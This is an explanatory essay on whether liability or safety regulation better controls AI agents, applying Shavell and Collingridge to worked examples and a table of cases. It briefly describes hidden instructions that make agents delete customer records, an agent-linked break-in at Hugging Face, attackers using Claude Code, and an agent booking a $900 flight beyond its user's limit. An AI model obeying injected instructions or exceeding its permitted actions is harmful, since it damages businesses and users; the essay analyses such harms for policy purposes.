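The haulier can sue only after an agent has corrupted its database. A rule requiring developers to monitor their agents might have prevented the damage, but only if lawmakers had known in advance what to require. The same choice between preventing harm and compensating for it afterwards arises with cars, drugs and factories. Researchers had studied it for decades before AI agents were sold.

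### Shavell's four conditions

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether lawsuits or safety regulation will control a risk better. Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, was writing about accidents and pollution, but the conditions apply to AI agents too:

- Knowledge: a company often knows more than the government about how its product could fail and what each precaution costs. Liability lets the company use that knowledge, while a poorly informed regulator may require the wrong precautions.
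- Ability to pay: a company with $1 million loses the same amount whether it causes $1 million of harm or $100 million. The threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger harm.
- Escape from lawsuits: a company has less to fear if victims cannot tell who harmed them, or if each victim has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.
- Administrative cost: courts deal only with harm that has occurred, while a regulator also has to check companies that would never have caused any.

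A drug company may know far more than the regulator about a new drug, which favours lawsuits, but still be unable to pay everyone the drug injures, which favours regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that either method can be better, and that using both generally works better than using one. A regulator can require the precautions it is sure about, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to take others that only it knows about.

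What victims know also matters. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that victims are often best placed to enforce the law, because they feel the harm and may know who caused it. But people who breathe in an odourless chemical may not know anything is wrong, so the government has to look for the harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments usually learn more about a technology as people use it, which is a reason to wait. David Collingridge described the drawback of waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

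California's compute threshold shows the difficulty of acting early, since most of the Claude models released the year after legislators set the threshold fell below it. The EU's rules for hiring agents may show the difficulty of acting late, because by the time they take effect in December 2027, many employers may have reorganised recruitment around agents that nobody had to test for bias.

Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than Collingridge's wording implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A factory may use a new process, for example, but regulators already understand what its smoke does to people's lungs. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they required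 cleaner ones, and the controls eventually caught up. According to the article, regulating this late counts as a success only if the damage does not become sudden or irreversible in the meantime.

Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. Yet the United States has had only one large commercial reactor failure, in 1979, and according to the article, its radiation is projected to cause no deaths. The article attributes the industry's record partly to the small number of plants, run by competent organisations with several layers of safeguards. The companies that train frontier models are also few and technically skilled. But the article lists technologies with broad, loosely defined abilities among the hardest to control, and AI agents fit that description well.

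To make technology easier to control, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and favouring technologies whose mistakes people can correct, according to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). A model on its developer's own servers is easier to correct than an open-weight model, because the developer can change it for every customer at once. But he also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that rely on specialised infrastructure. A business that can run its agent on any of a dozen open-weight models depends less on one developer's decisions. Collingridge's advice therefore supports both sides of the dispute over open models.

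### Blunt rules and certain penalties

Rules are less precise the earlier they apply, as Curl and Rozenshtein explain. The same ability lets a model write phishing emails and honest advertisements, and its developer cannot always tell which a customer wants. A deployer knows more about how the model is used, so it can, for example, forbid political advertisements without limiting political discussion. But such precise rules require somebody to watch individual uses, and thousands of deployers may lack the money or the motive to do it.

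A rule also has to be enforceable. *Mapping AI Policy* suggests asking whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency will enforce the rule, and whether the penalty is enough to deter violations. California can easily check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but checking whether the developer follows it is much harder, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Frequent inspections with small fines should therefore work better than rare inspections with large fines, even when the expected fine is the same. Suppose a business can save $2,000 by skipping a safety measure. If inspectors check 1% of businesses and fine violators $100,000, the expected fine is $1,000. If they check 10% and fine violators $10,000, it is also $1,000. A business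 that only compared the expected fine with the saving would skip the measure under either policy, and a large company with a legal department may be more likely to decide this way.

Shavell describes a different remedy for weak enforcement. If courts hold a company liable for only one in five of the harms it causes, they can multiply the damages by five, so that on average the company pays for all the harm. This works only if the company can afford the multiplied damages.

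### A worked example: one flaw in 1,000 businesses

In a hypothetical example, a thousand businesses run agents on the same model, and hidden instructions in a message can make any of these agents delete customer records. Each year there is a 10% chance that criminals discover the flaw and attack all the businesses, costing each one $100,000. The expected harm is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million a year.

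Shavell's standard model of accidents adds the cost of precautions, *x*, to the harm, *h*, multiplied by its probability, *p(x)*, which falls as spending on precautions rises. Comparing the three policies below requires two more terms:

Total cost = *x* + legitimate uses lost + *p(x)h* + legal costs

**Upstream fix.** The developer spends $500,000 retraining the model to refuse large deletions, which cuts the chance of a successful attack to 1%. Some businesses had good reasons to delete records in bulk, so the average business loses $2,000 of useful work. The total cost is $0.5 million + $2 million + $1 million = $3.5 million.

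**Downstream fixes.** The law requires every business to limit what its agent can delete. The limit costs each business $2,000, blocks no useful work and fully protects a business that adopts it, but only 70% comply. Those 700 businesses spend $1.4 million, and the expected harm to the other 300 is $3 million, for a total of $4.4 million.

**Compensation.** The law requires no fix but makes the developer strictly liable. An attack would lead to $10 million in legal costs, or $1 million a year on average, which brings the total to $11 million a year. The developer has only $20 million to pay claims, so the victims of an attack would bear $80 million of the harm themselves.

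The prospect of paying damages may not lead the developer to fix the flaw. If customers paid $2 million less for the more restricted model, the fix would cost the developer $2.5 million in total. If it did nothing, it would expect to pay only 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, in damages. It would therefore leave the flaw in place, even though the fix would prevent $9 million of expected harm.

| Change in the assumptions | Upstream fix | Downstream fixes | Compensation |
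|---|---|---|---|
| None | **$3.5 million** | $4.4 million | $11 million |
| 90% of businesses comply | $3.5 million | **$2.8 million** | $11 million |
| Each business loses $4,000 of useful work | $5.5 million | **$4.4 million** | $11 million |
| The developer can pay the full $100 million | **$3.5 million** | $4.4 million | $3.6 million |
| The chance of an attack is 1% | $2.6 million | $1.7 million | **$1.1 million** |

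Downstream fixes become cheaper than the upstream fix when more than about 81% of businesses comply, or when the upstream fix costs each business more than $2,900 worth of useful work. Compensation costs almost as little as the upstream fix if the developer can pay in full, because the developer then fixes the flaw voluntarily.

The cost ranking depends most on the chance of an attack. Downstream fixes are cheapest if the chance is between about 1.75% and 5.5%, and compensation is cheapest if it is lower. At 1%, the original ranking is reversed. Even then, the victims of an attack would bear most of the loss, so the cheapest policy is not necessarily the fairest. The figures leave out the cost of enforcing the two rules, which would probably be higher for 1,000 businesses than for one developer.

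Governments could also charge the developer for the risk before any harm occurs. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm could not pay for the damage, but it could pay the expected harm of $10,000. In the example of the 1,000 businesses, the charge would be $10 million a year with the flaw and $1 million without it, so the developer would choose to spend $2.5 million on the fix. But the government would have to estimate the chance of an attack in advance, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for a new kind of agent.

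### The eight cases side by side

The hiring agent, the refund agent, the $900 flight and the haulier are invented examples. They help explain how the rules work but are not evidence of how often such harm occurs.

| Case | Who knew of the problem | Who could act | Speed of the harm | Reversible? | Who could pay | Gap in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI | No harm reported | OpenAI could withdraw the model | OpenAI | The developer writes the framework it must follow |
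| Hugging Face | Separate teams at OpenAI, each in part | OpenAI | Three days | Mostly, but not the exposure of private data | OpenAI | No specific duty to monitor internal tests |
| Hiring agent | Nobody, until someone tests for bias | The builder | Months | Only until the employer fills the post | The builder and the employer | Most duties start in December 2027 |
| Refund agent | The shop, if it checks its logs | The shop | Months | Yes, by paying refunds late | The shop | No explicit duty to review past refusals |
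| Comet on Amazon | Perplexity and Amazon, each in part | Both | Minutes per order | Usually, by cancelling the order | Both | Hacking law leaves open whose permission counts |
| $900 flight | The customer, who knew her limit | The company behind the agent or wallet | Seconds | For 24 hours on many bookings | The agent's company or the bank | The customer probably bears the loss |
| Claude Code campaign | The attackers, and later Anthropic | Anthropic and the targets | Several requests a second | Not for stolen data | Nobody within easy reach of a court | Prosecution hardly deters foreign spies |
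| Haulier's database | Perhaps the developer | The developer and the distributor | During one booking | Repairs are possible, but the business is lost | The developer | A careful developer owes nothing under negligence law |

The hiring and refund agents fit Shavell's conditions well. A rejected applicant rarely learns that her chess team counted against her, and few customers would sue over £40. Lawsuits would therefore put little pressure on the companies, while a regulator could order tests or examine the logs. Curl and Rozenshtein add that late intervention makes victims bear the harm and then pay for lawyers, whereas companies and, through higher prices, their customers pay for prevention.

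In the Claude Code campaign, the people at fault were out of the law's reach. Shavell's 2005 survey discusses making another party liable in such cases if it has some control over the wrongdoer, such as a lender that can withhold money. Anthropic had similar control because it could close the attackers' accounts. Liability would give the company more reason to detect attacks early, but also to demand passports from honest customers.

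The haulier's case has most of the features that favour lawsuits. The haulier knows it has suffered harm, it can identify the agent, and the developer can probably pay. Under negligence law, though, the haulier would still bear the loss if the developer had been careful, so strict liability suits the case better.

The Hugging Face incident fits Shavell's argument less well. OpenAI knew more about its models than any regulator did, and it could pay for the damage. Under those two conditions, the threat of a lawsuit should have been enough to prevent the break-in, but it was not. Shavell compares what a company knows with what the government knows, but no single team at OpenAI had all the information. A duty to monitor tests would have given the company a reason to bring that information together. Hugging Face also could not have sued anyone when it announced the intrusion, because it did not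 know whose agents were responsible.

GPT-5.3-Codex caused no reported harm that a court could compensate, so only an early rule could apply. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity hardly fits Shavell's conditions, because the companies disagree about whether the agent's visits are harmful. Parties that know each other can sometimes settle such a dispute by bargaining, as Amazon and Perplexity once hoped to do, but a private deal might do little for shoppers or rival makers of agents.

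*Mapping AI Policy* recommends prevention for harms that are fast or hard to reverse. Some harms are only one of these. The agent buys the $900 ticket in seconds, but the customer can often cancel it the same day. Bias in hiring builds up slowly, yet a rejected applicant cannot get the job once someone else has it.

### Acting early on developers, or preparing everyone else

People who want governments to intervene early, at frontier developers, worry mainly about harms that no company could pay for and no court could reverse. They would rather stop a dangerous model at the few companies able to build it than at the thousands of businesses that might use it. Amodei, for example, proposes federal tests and powers to block training. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Curl and Rozenshtein quote, think the essential role of regulation is "to proactively prevent harms from unsafe architectures",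 and want governments to support the development of safer ones.

The case for early intervention is strongest when the harm is very large, because a regulator that waited for proof of the danger might not get it until the catastrophe happened. The main drawbacks of acting early are that a mistaken rule would delay or prevent useful products, and that the officials and companies in charge would gain power.

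The other position puts more weight on how well society can withstand failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than technical progress will. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

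Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others take the obstacles seriously but want to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

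They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. It includes measures that limit the damage from attacks and accidents, such as fixing software flaws, reporting incidents and preparing for emergencies. Curl and Rozenshtein also recommend strengthening defences where possible, because restrictions on dangerous abilities encourage people to find ways around them and often require more centralised power.

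Resilience can require early intervention, since a hospital has to secure its network before an agent attacks it. The two positions differ more over who should prepare, the developer or everyone the technology might affect, than over when. They are largely compatible. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes making models safer, and a government could require tests of frontier models while also paying hospitals to improve their security. The dispute is mostly about which approach should get more of a government's limited money, staff and political support.

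### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree about how soon AI could automate the research that produces better AI. If it did so quickly, regulators might have only months to respond to each new generation of models. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly. In their first tests, in mid-2026, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. The tests predate the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers plan to repeat them as models improve.

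They also disagree about how much slow-moving institutions protect the public. A hospital may take years to adopt an AI agent because it has to train staff, satisfy regulators and change its routines. This delays any harm from the hospital's own agent, along with the benefits. But a criminal can use an agent to attack the hospital without waiting for the hospital to adopt one. The argument that slow adoption protects the public is therefore more convincing for errors in hiring or medicine than for cyberattacks. Slow institutions can even make attacks worse, for example when a hospital takes a year to install a security update.

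The comparison also depends on whether governments can keep dangerous abilities scarce. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even when attackers have such models. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months, but supporters of early action could reply that even a short delay is valuable if defenders use it well. Whether they do depends partly on resilience. Many organisations had evidently not fixed the familiar weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks that Britain's cyber agency described, although they had already had time to do so.

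Finally, nobody knows whether small failures will give enough warning of large ones. If they do, governments can learn from them and tighten the rules, as they did with car exhaust. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that they will, since the damage was limited and by October the White House had told companies to report such incidents. It is also evidence that companies can miss a warning, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in.
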